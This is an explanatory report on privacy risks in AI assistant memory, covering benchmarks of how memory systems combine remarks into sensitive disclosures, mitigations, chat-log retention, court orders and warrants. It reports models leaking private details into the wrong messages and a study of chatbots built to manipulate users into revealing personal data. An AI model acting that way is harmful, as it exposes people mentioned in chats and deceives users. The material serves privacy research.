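Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a test called MemJoin around this difficulty. In one example, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another conversation, the user mentions the programme code on the booking, and later finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these details reveal who is going to counselling, where and when. The user then asks for a packing list for the next appointment, which the assistant can write without mentioning counselling.

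MemJoin has 288 synthetic cases of this kind. The researchers built each case from a secret that ties a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date, and scattered the facts over four or five conversations. Three language models checked every case. All three had to find that no single conversation tied the person to the service, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from all the conversations together. None could still recover it after the researchers broke one of the references between conversations.

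The researchers ran the cases through six memory systems that developers can attach to a model. Each system read the conversations in order, wrote its own notes and retrieved up to five of them for the later task. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, then wrote the answer, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. The researchers tried each case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two answers stated the service, place and date and tied them to the right person.

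| What the model received | Trials in which all three facts reached the model | Cases disclosed from retrieved notes | Cases disclosed from all stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 65% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 82% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| The full conversations | 100% | 22.9% | n/a |

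The second column is for retrieved notes. With no history at all, the model never disclosed a secret.

Replacing conversations with notes cut disclosure by between 40% and 75%, although nobody had designed these systems to protect secrets. Disclosure fell partly because the systems lost information. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but its notes contained the service, place and date in only 60% of trials. When all three facts were there, 13.8% of the answers stated the secret, about the same as for A-Mem. Retrieval also left out some facts, since disclosure rose under every system when the researchers supplied all its notes.

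Each system's notes also led the model to disclose between one and 15 secrets that it hadn't disclosed from the full conversations. The headline rates exclude partial disclosures. With MemGPT, 93 of the 864 answers stated the whole secret, and another 131 stated part of it.

### Removing the links but keeping the facts

The researchers then tested whether the facts or the links between them mattered more. When several notes shared a name or identifier, they replaced it with a different label each time it appeared. For example, two notes about Ben would become one about "Person 4" and one about "Person 9". They compared the answers before and after this change in 207 cases where the notes still showed the service, place and date.

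Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% of cases with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. When the model received the original conversations as separate items, disclosure fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. The model still had every fact that made up the secret, so much of the danger must have come from the cues that showed the facts belonged together.

Removing the cues made the assistant less helpful. On tasks that called for specific content, completion changed little, but the share of full or partial refusals rose from 10% to 20% with A-Mem and from 14% to 25% with MemGPT. Similarly, if the assistant used by Ben's manager knows only that "Person 4" is away on Tuesdays, it can't put Ben on the rota.

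### Five remedies compared

Cue removal was one of five remedies that Yang and colleagues tried on A-Mem and MemGPT. The others were:

- a stronger privacy instruction, which told the model to use as little as possible and warned it about combining records
- masking, in which a model replaced names, organisations and places in each note with placeholders and made dates vaguer
- retrieving only the top note instead of up to five
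- filtering, in which a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, deleted phrases from the finished answer or replaced it with a refusal.

| Remedy | Disclosure, A-Mem | Completion, A-Mem | Disclosure, MemGPT | Completion, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Removing linking cues | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
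| One note only | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

The instruction helped with MemGPT but made no clear difference with A-Mem, so a provider couldn't rely on it. Masking and the one-note limit stopped every disclosure because the model never received all three facts. Masking also removed much of what made the notes useful, and the model completed fewer tasks with masked notes than the 12.8% it completed without notes.

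Filtering appears to be an exception because it nearly eliminated disclosure and raised completion, but the rise comes from how the researchers defined completion. In 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counted as complete only if it also left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details turned failures into successes. Average completion on these tasks across the six systems rose from 21.4% to 54.8%. On the other 204 tasks, which only required certain content, completion went from 13.6% to 12.0%, which could be chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%.

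The filter removed the secrets with little downside, but it didn't make the assistant better at its work. The researchers told the filter who would receive each answer and which kinds of information that person was allowed to have. A real assistant wouldn't have that list when Ben's manager asks for a reference. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own edits.

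In a separate comparison, the researchers used a version of a 7-billion-parameter model that others had trained to respect contextual integrity. It disclosed between 0.3% and 1.0% of the secrets, about half as many as the version without that training did under the same instructions. But its average completion on the 204 content tasks was under 4%, compared with about 9% for the other version.

### How far MemJoin applies to Ben

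The models that wrote answers in MemJoin were all small and openly available. Seven of them, with 3 billion to 31 billion parameters, disclosed between 0.7% and 20.1% of the secrets, depending on the model, its settings and the memory system. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The results may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude, whose models are far more capable.

Qwen3.5-9B also completed few tasks in every condition. It completed only 18.1% even with the full conversations, so the comparisons of usefulness depend on a few dozen successes. Masking notes could lower a stronger model's completion rate by more, though such a model might also be better at working around missing links.

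The secrets in MemJoin belong to the users, who already know them. Ben's manager doesn't know his secret, so an answer could disclose it to her even if nobody else reads it. MemJoin's secrets can also be deduced with certainty from codes and cross-references in the conversations, whereas Ben's three remarks only make an illness likely, and only to a reader who knows something about dialysis. MemJoin is therefore good evidence about joining notes but weak evidence about guessing from them.

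### When memory grows

Other tests start with a finished memory and measure what happens as it gets larger. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, including their income, health and legal troubles. They asked models to write messages for these people in about 46 situations per person, such as applying for a loan or seeing a doctor. A detail could be necessary in one message and out of place in another. The researchers had GPT-5 judge which details belonged in each situation from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the judgements on which all three agreed.

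They then counted the details that a model revealed at least once in the wrong place. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of them after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. Among the other models, GPT-4o revealed the fewest (14.8%) but included only 44% of the necessary details. Qwen-3 32B included 58% of the necessary details and revealed 69.1% in the wrong place. In one message to an employer's benefits office, a model gave the case number of the user's divorce.

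This count can only go up with use, because a detail revealed wrongly even once is counted permanently. A further experiment is better evidence for keeping less. The researchers held the necessary details constant for five of the invented people and gradually added details that didn't belong in the message. As they did, GPT-5 revealed more of the wrong details but no more of the necessary ones, so the extra memory did harm without improving the messages. A designer still couldn't have safely deleted the extra details, since a detail that is out of place in a loan application may be essential at the doctor's.

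Instructions to be discreet didn't solve the problem. Under the stricter prompts, GPT-5 revealed fewer details it should have withheld, but it also left out more of the necessary ones. Training has worked better in at least one test. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 CIMemories tasks, a small Qwen model had revealed about 26% of the details it should have withheld, and under 5% when trained with a method designed for deciding what to reveal. But later training may undo this restraint. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that seemingly harmless training for helpfulness can make a model volunteer private details from memory, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

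*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that contain information about many people. It describes an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes them in its reply. The first patient is a mentioned person, and neither she nor the staff were careless.

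To measure the effect of growing memory, the researchers built two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice with 13 patients and one for a university office. They also used real emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They fed the assistant the first part of a stream, froze its memory and gave it 40 test requests. They repeated this with longer parts of the stream, using the same requests. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the same model answered safely without any memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note.

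Unsafe answers generally became more common as the memory grew. On the invented streams, systems that searched widely through old material reached rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that kept to recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers had chosen requests that caused problems in a trial run, so everyday rates would be lower, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

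Summaries also introduced false information. In one case, separate emails said that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The system condensed these figures into a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. A summary that seems to reveal less about each person can therefore still reach the wrong colleague, and in this case it led to a false promise. ChatGPT's newer memory also uses summaries, though Al-Tawaha and colleagues didn't test it.

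### Retrieving only what the task needs

A narrower memory search might prevent unwanted combinations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 test cases in which a memory from one part of a user's life could distort an answer about another, and 100 in which the model needed a memory to answer well. Each case contained between 4 and 16 memories. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on the distortion cases was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for difficult cases and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong, so these figures don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

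When a user asked about somebody in a similar situation, models often applied the user's traits to that person, failing in 45% of such cases on average. For example, if a user has diabetes, an assistant might plan her colleague's lunch as if he had it too.

The researchers tried supplying only memories whose embeddings were close enough to the request. At the strictest setting, the average rate of distorted answers fell from 50% to zero, but the model failed to properly use a helpful memory in 97% of the cases that needed one, up from 20%. Having another model choose the memories worked better. It reduced distorted answers to 31%, while failures to properly use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

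A note's similarity to a request is a poor guide to whether the assistant needs it. A request for a rota may share few words with a note that Ben "has to be back by Thursday night", even though the assistant needs that note to write the rota. A request for advice on Ben's tiredness would closely match notes about his diet, which the assistant may not need.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects the retrieved notes before the model answers. It compares the people and facts in the request with those in the notes to find mismatches, such as one patient's treatment in a reply to another. It caught 97.0% of the unsafe answers in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office. But the researchers' scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings in the medical practice and 40% in the university office were correct. If the software responded to each warning by answering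 without memory, it would often discard notes that were safe to use.

Neither method would protect Ben when his manager plans the three-day outing, because even a perfect judge of relevance would retrieve all three remarks.

### Hints in a careful answer

An assistant can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. The *InferPriv* test measures this kind of leak, which MemJoin and CIMemories don't count. Each of its 950 cases combines an invented user's ordinary memories with three records that point to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant replies to a routine request, for example from someone booking hotels for a conference. A separate model then tries to infer private information about the user from the reply alone.

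In one example, the assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, though nobody had asked it to arrange either. The reply never mentions diabetes, but the person booking the room could easily guess it.

The researchers told the models not to overshare and took five replies for each case. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in under 1% of cases, but the guessing model still worked it out in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively. It had three guesses, and a case counted if any of the five replies gave the condition away. These figures subtract lucky guesses, which the researchers estimated by giving the assistant the same memory without the three records. More reasoning effort did not consistently reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's leaks.

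Removing the name of the condition from the records barely made it harder to guess. The guesser's first guess was right in 21.0% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases with the original records and in 20.6% after the researchers deleted words such as "diabetes" but left the insulin and the glucose monitor. A plain statement that the user has diabetes led to fewer correct guesses (14.0%). The everyday details gave the assistant more to act on, and its actions revealed the condition. This counts against filters that delete diagnoses but keep habits. Such a filter would keep all three of Ben's remarks, because they all describe habits.

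InferPriv also suggests a simple improvement. The assistant could ask whether the hotel room has a fridge without saying why the user needs one, and show the user any revealing request before sending it. In cases with necessary requirements, the models satisfied all of them at least 90% of the time, so users would lose little if assistants stopped volunteering unnecessary details.

### Keeping notes apart by subject

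Some designs keep every note but store the notes in separate groups. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort each user's memories under headings such as health, employment and schedule. The assistant still received all the memories, but no longer as one long list. The researchers tested seven models on PersistBench.

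| Method | Change in distorted answers | Change in failures to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven fixed headings | Down 5.7 points | 23.3% to 24.4% |
| Fixed headings plus new ones where needed | Down 8.8 points | 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 56.2% to 24.4% | 23.3% to 71.3% |

Flexible headings were the only method that improved both results, but the gain was modest. With them, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a distorted answer in 55% of cases, down from 69%. The method worked worst when a memory belonged under more than one heading or touched on another subject.

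Ben's details would be hard to sort. His mornings belong under schedule, but his diet could go under health or social life, and putting it under health would make it look more medical than it did in the lunch order. CIMemories also found that models often share the right kind of information but too much of it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, along with 14% of those it shouldn't have had. Headings can't prevent this because the necessary and unnecessary details are under the same heading.

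The choice of headings also matters. In one example of flexible sorting, the model created a heading for family and filed the user's husband there. If an assistant created a heading for each colleague, it would put Ben's mornings, diet and travel limit together under his name, which is the opposite of removing the linking cues.

### Keeping notes apart by audience

Another design, proposed in *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026), is for assistants that talk to several people on their owner's behalf. It labels each memory with the people who were present when the assistant learned it. The application may give the memory to the model only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. The assistant could therefore use a fact from a group chat in a later private chat with one of the members, but couldn't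 bring a fact from that private chat into the group.

The software applies this rule before the model receives any text, so the rule doesn't depend on the model's discretion. Liu tested it on 79 invented scenarios and found no forbidden memory in the text given to the model, which is the result the rule guarantees if the software applies it correctly.

In a larger study, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) extended the rule to summaries. A summary that draws on two conversations may go only to people who were in both, unless the software can split it into separate parts. In 10,000 invented histories, no forbidden item reached any of the 200,000 contexts that the protected systems assembled. A system that searched by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The protected systems were also better at finding memories that the people present were entitled to use,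 because forbidden ones no longer took up space in the results.

The rule would help Ben in one of the situations that worry him most. If the assistant wrote directly to his prospective employer, it couldn't use the note about his mornings, since the employer wasn't there when the manager shared it. But if the manager asked for a draft in her own chat and sent it herself, the rule would allow the note, because she was the only person present when she typed it and the assistant's owner may see everything. For the same reason, the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from combining all three remarks when she plans the outing.

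The labels record who heard a fact but not who it is about. If Ben wrote to the assistant himself, the rule would prevent it from using the notes about him in its reply. That would keep what the manager said confidential, but it would also prevent Ben from finding out that a note was wrong.

### Which stage works best

The evidence favours filtering the assistant's answer to stop it from stating a combination. In MemJoin, filtering removed nearly all the secrets with little loss of ordinary content, and it happens once the task and the reader are known. But the filter needs a reliable account of what the reader should know, and InferPriv shows that it would also have to check for hints. Filtering the answer also leaves the stored notes unchanged, so it doesn't protect them from a thief, an investigator or a curious employee who reads them directly.

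Of the remedies in MemJoin that change what the model receives, removing linking cues best balanced limiting disclosure against completing tasks. It cut disclosure by more than half and left task completion about the same, although refusals rose. The researchers removed the cues after the systems had written and retrieved their notes. A provider that wanted to protect the stored record would have to remove them earlier, when it is harder to know which links later tasks will need. Masking, which the researchers also applied only after retrieval, reduced task completion more than any other remedy, so saving every note in masked form would probably reduce it too. An assistant can still decline to save details it is unlikely to need again.

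The stages would affect Ben's details differently:

| Stage | Mornings | Bananas and tomatoes | Limit on travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Saved, because every rota needs them | Saved for future meals | Not saved, because it mattered for one trade fair |
| Linking | Saved with his name | Saved as "one guest", without his name | Saved without his name, if at all |
| Retrieving, for a rota | Used | Left out | Left out |
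| Retrieving, for the staff outing | Used | Used | Used |
| Answering, in a job reference | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

Leaving out the travel limit would do the most to reduce what the saved notes reveal about Ben. In the invented calculation, the estimated chance that he is on dialysis falls from 75% to 23% without it, and his manager loses almost nothing until she plans another trip. But the remark is still in the chat log from April, and an assistant that searches old conversations could find it.

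## Whether shorter retention protects the people mentioned

Ben's travel remark will stay in the April chat log until his manager or the provider deletes it. If providers deleted chats sooner, anyone who got into the record would find fewer details about him. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, considers this a big part of data minimisation, because a company shouldn't keep data longer than it needs. How much earlier deletion would help Ben depends on who reads the record and how soon.

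### Who can read the record

The provider's staff have the easiest access. Google's human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and OpenAI has used ChatGPT conversations in bulk for its own research. According to a court motion by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023 to study how its models repeat copyrighted text. It had removed identifying details from the conversations. OpenAI still had this collection in 2026, so a research copy can last for years.

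A retention limit protects people from a breach only if the company has deleted the chats that mention them before the breach happens. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some of them containing chat history. The entries went back only to 6 January, about three weeks earlier, so a 30-day limit would have made no difference. A limit helps more when a company has been storing chats for years.

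Some people can read a user's chats without going through the provider, by opening the user's account or finding copies at the user's home. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism suspect who, according to police, gave them a passcode and agreed to a search of the phone. Police found conversations in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A violent partner who knows the passcode could read a chat history just as easily. In another case, according to an analysis by the lawyer Rome, investigators went to a fraud defendant's home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with an AI platform. Deletion by the provider wouldn't have removed those copies.

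Civil litigants can ask a court for chats, with mixed success. In June 2026 a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for one user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). That rule protects the user's preparation for court, so it would protect people mentioned in the chats only by chance. It would not help Ben, whose manager was preparing a rota.

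### When a court overrode deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to build its products. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it repeated their work. OpenAI was promising users that it would permanently erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them.

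In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. Four months later OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do either without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

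Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. The order also covered chats that users deleted to protect a friend.

The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, most of them news sites.

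In October 2025 OpenAI updated its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) to say that a small legal and security team held this data, which dated from April to September, and that nobody outside would receive it "at this time". If Ben's manager was in the United States, OpenAI would still have to keep any chat about him that she had deleted in June 2025. If she was in Britain, OpenAI could since have erased it.

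### The chats that OpenAI handed over

The publishers have received a different set of chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as an initial step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

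OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. By then OpenAI had delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, created before the company began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The publishers say the research collection of 78 million was among the logs Wang ordered OpenAI to produce.

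The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample of 20 million left out deleted and temporary chats. Users who deleted a chat early enough therefore kept it, and anyone it mentioned, out of that sample. The publishers complain that OpenAI lost more than a million of the chosen conversations, about 5%, because it went on deleting chats after Wang's order. These deletions, which the publishers call misconduct, benefited the people mentioned in the lost chats. On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions over this and other conduct. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied on 14 August that they were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine practices. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright case was still awaiting a decision on 2 November.

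Random sampling also protects people from aggregation. If a sample takes one conversation in a thousand, the chance that it includes all three conversations about Ben is one in a billion. Sampling does less for someone whose whole story is in one long chat. Removing names helps too, though language models can often identify people without them.

Neither judge accepted that privacy should prevent disclosure. According to the publishers' motion, Stein thought users had weaker privacy interests than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ben, who gave OpenAI nothing. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a filing in which OpenAI objected that its users had no opportunity to defend their information. People mentioned in the chats are worse off than users,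 because they don't know which chats mention them.

OpenAI isn't the only provider to have handed over chats. OpenAI says Wang and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit.

### Warrants for chat logs

In September 2025 American investigators obtained what appears to be the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Earlier ones may still be under seal (Stanford CIS, 2025). The investigators were looking for the administrator of several websites that shared images of child sexual abuse, and knew that person only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had repeated two prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

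The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt around 18 April 2025, and to supply the person's name, session histories and IP addresses for that month. The police had used the prompt as a linking cue. A similar search could also find a user by what they had said about somebody else, if investigators knew the wording.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify the warrant. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a probable reverse warrant, in which police start with a piece of data and ask a company whose it is. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, call it targeted because the police already had a suspect. They think a demand for every user who had asked about a given subject would be much harder to defend. Such a demand would also be worse for the people mentioned, because it could give police the chats of many users who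 had done nothing except talk about someone.

Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that *Chatrie* undercuts the claim that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. They warn that the ruling isn't enough by itself, because it concerned location data, and would combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. If other courts agree, police will need a judge's approval to obtain a chat log from the provider. OpenAI's written policy is looser. The company requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it discloses user data to American authorities, except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2025).

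Even with a warrant requirement, how long a company keeps chats affects how much investigators can find. In the child abuse case, they wanted a prompt that was about five months old. If OpenAI had erased every chat after 30 days, it might have had no matching record. At the time, it was also preserving deleted chats for the copyright case. It has said it can use those chats only to meet legal obligations, but these include complying with a warrant, so chats preserved for one case could be disclosed in another.

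### Whether Ben could object

American courts don't appear to have ruled on whether someone mentioned in another person's AI chats can challenge a search of those chats. Older decisions suggest that the challenge would fail. In *Alderman v. United States* (1969), a case about illegal eavesdropping, the Supreme Court let defendants object only if the government had overheard their own conversations or listened in on their premises, so someone whom other people had merely discussed could not object.

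*United States v. Payner* (1980) is closer still, because the evidence was in written records. An informant for the tax authorities took a banker's briefcase without permission, and agents photographed about 400 documents. The documents led to evidence that Jack Payner, a customer of the bank, had lied on a tax return. The Supreme Court did not defend the search, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the briefcase wasn't Payner's. Ben's remarks are likewise in his manager's account, not his own.

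These cases concern evidence in criminal trials. Ben isn't suspected of anything, so he would probably never learn that the police had read about him. Users have a better chance to object in time. In *United States v. Kim*, a securities fraud case, the defence challenged a warrant for the defendant's ChatGPT records on 15 June 2026, and the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided, according to Inner City Press (2026). She later let the warrant stand, but said the defendant could still claim legal privilege over particular items. If she had blocked it, anyone he had mentioned would also have benefited.

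Because Ben can't contest access, he has more to gain from early deletion than his manager does. Once the provider erases a remark about Ben, nobody can obtain it with a warrant or subpoena.

### What "30 days" means

For most ChatGPT users, OpenAI's advertised one-month retention period begins only when they delete the chat. The advertised period can give the impression that remarks are deleted a month after they are made. The table gives the terms OpenAI published in 2025.

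| OpenAI service | Who controls how long chats last | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business | The user | OpenAI erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators | OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days |
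| Access for software developers | The developer, for stored application data | OpenAI removes logs 30 days after use |
| Zero Data Retention, for approved developers | Nobody, because OpenAI keeps no log | Nothing remains to erase |

Legal duties can override all but the last of these, and for personal accounts OpenAI also makes an exception for security. Ben's manager probably never deletes her old rotas, so on a personal account the log of his mornings could last as long as the account does.

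Other companies' terms have varied even more. In August 2025 Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who let it train on their chats, and kept its existing 30-day period for the rest. In 2025 Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but it kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. A chat about Ben could therefore be kept longer if a reviewer had read it.

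### What deletion leaves behind

Saved memories and summaries can outlive the chats they came from, and may then be harder to correct because the user can no longer see what they were based on. If the assistant had guessed in April that Ben was ill and stored the guess, deleting his three remarks would leave the guess in place. The deletion might also remove evidence against the guess, such as a later comment that he looks after a child on those mornings.

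Companies also move old chats into storage without destroying them. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them for longer storage. The publishers say that by July 2026 it had compressed tens of billions of logs, which made them unsearchable. But OpenAI recovered millions of conversations from storage for the sample, so compressed logs still exist. They have something like the "practical obscurity" of paper files in distant courthouses, which ends when somebody has a reason to pay for a search.

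Safety rules can extend retention too. In 2025 Anthropic kept chats for up to two years if its software had flagged them as breaking its usage rules. Conversations about violence or abuse are probably more likely than most to be flagged by mistake, and they often describe other people at their most vulnerable. Deleting a chat also doesn't undo any training a company has already done on it.

### Ben's six weeks

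Suppose the manager mentioned Ben's mornings on 3 March, the foods on 17 March and the limit on travel on 14 April. If the provider erased each chat 30 days after she typed it, the first remark would disappear on 2 April, before she made the third, so the log would never contain all three.

That changes if the assistant has saved any of the remarks as memories, which don't expire with the chat. Using the invented figures from the earlier calculation, the table estimates the probability that someone reading the whole record on a given day would assign to Ben being on dialysis.

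| What the provider keeps | 14 April | 20 April | 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, indefinitely | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chats for 30 days, no saved memories | 13% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chats for 30 days, plus a saved memory of the mornings | 75% | 17% | 2% |
| Chats for 30 days, plus saved memories of the mornings and the foods | 75% | 75% | 23% |

With no saved memories, a 30-day limit works very well. One saved memory is enough to bring all three remarks together, but only until the chat about food expires on 16 April. With two, the combination lasts until 14 May and returns if she mentions his travel again. The last row is the most realistic, because assistants tend to save lasting facts such as Ben's timetable and diet.

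A longer limit allows a longer overlap. All three chats would be in the log together for three days if the provider kept chats for 45 days, and for well over a year if it kept them for 18 months. Even three days would be enough if the manager happened to ask about the staff outing during that time.

Repetition weakens the limit further. Without a saved memory, the manager has to explain Ben's mornings every time she writes a rota. If she does so in early April, the log will hold a new copy, and all three remarks will still be there together on 14 April. Short retention therefore works best on facts that come up once and does much less about habits.

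Lermen and colleagues' film-forum results suggest that deleting old remarks would help, because matching became easier as shared details accumulated. But a short retention limit would do little to hide facts such as country or gender, which Zaman and Garimella's model usually inferred early in a person's history.

### What short retention costs

The daughter who mentioned her father's warfarin in March and asked about painkillers in May would get no warning from an assistant that no longer had the first remark. A saved memory would solve that problem, but saved memories also kept information about Ben past the 30-day limit. Readers can't tell from a note's age whether it will protect someone or expose them.

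Deletion can also destroy evidence that the people mentioned, or users themselves, need. If Ben's manager passed him over for promotion because the assistant suggested he was ill, the chat might be the only proof of the reason. A woman leaving a violent partner might want the account of his behaviour that she typed over several months. She could save a copy, though he might find it. Ben has no access to his manager's chat, so he would have to suspect what had happened and get a court to demand the log before it expired.

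Investigations of misuse also need older chats. A stalker could ask an assistant about a victim's street, gym and working hours in separate conversations over several months. Each request might look harmless, so the provider would notice the pattern only by looking at them together. The combined record then protects the person it describes. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI told the court that it holds chats for 30 days even when they are marked for deletion, "so that we can go back". That helps with a recent incident, but 30 days is too short to show a pattern that takes six months to develop.

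A provider could reduce these drawbacks by keeping different remarks for different lengths of time. The warfarin note could last until the daughter removes it, and the note about Ben's mornings until the summer rota ends in September. The provider could delete the remark about travel from both the memory and the chat log as soon as the trade fair ends. The software could set that deletion date from the date of the fair, without inferring that Ben might be ill.

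## Whether assistants can be made to ask for less

Deletion deals with remarks that Ben's manager has already typed. An assistant that didn't ask for details about Ben beyond what its task needs would keep some of them from being typed at all. How much this helps depends partly on whether people answer when software asks about private matters, and a randomised experiment found that most do.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely available models. They randomly assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot. Most participants lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly all had used ChatGPT. Participants could talk about anything, and at first they knew only that the study was about their experience of the chat. The researchers explained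 the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

The benign chatbots had default instructions. The direct ones openly asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit ones were meant to help with the user's request first and then ask. The reciprocal ones did the same but added sympathy, reassurance and short accounts of other people's experiences. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation in 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers.

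| Style | Personal details drawn out | How participants saw the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, close to none in most conversations | Low risk and trustworthy |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Riskier and less trustworthy, with too many questions that seemed irrelevant |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Much the same as direct |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | The least risky of the three that sought information, and as trustworthy as benign |

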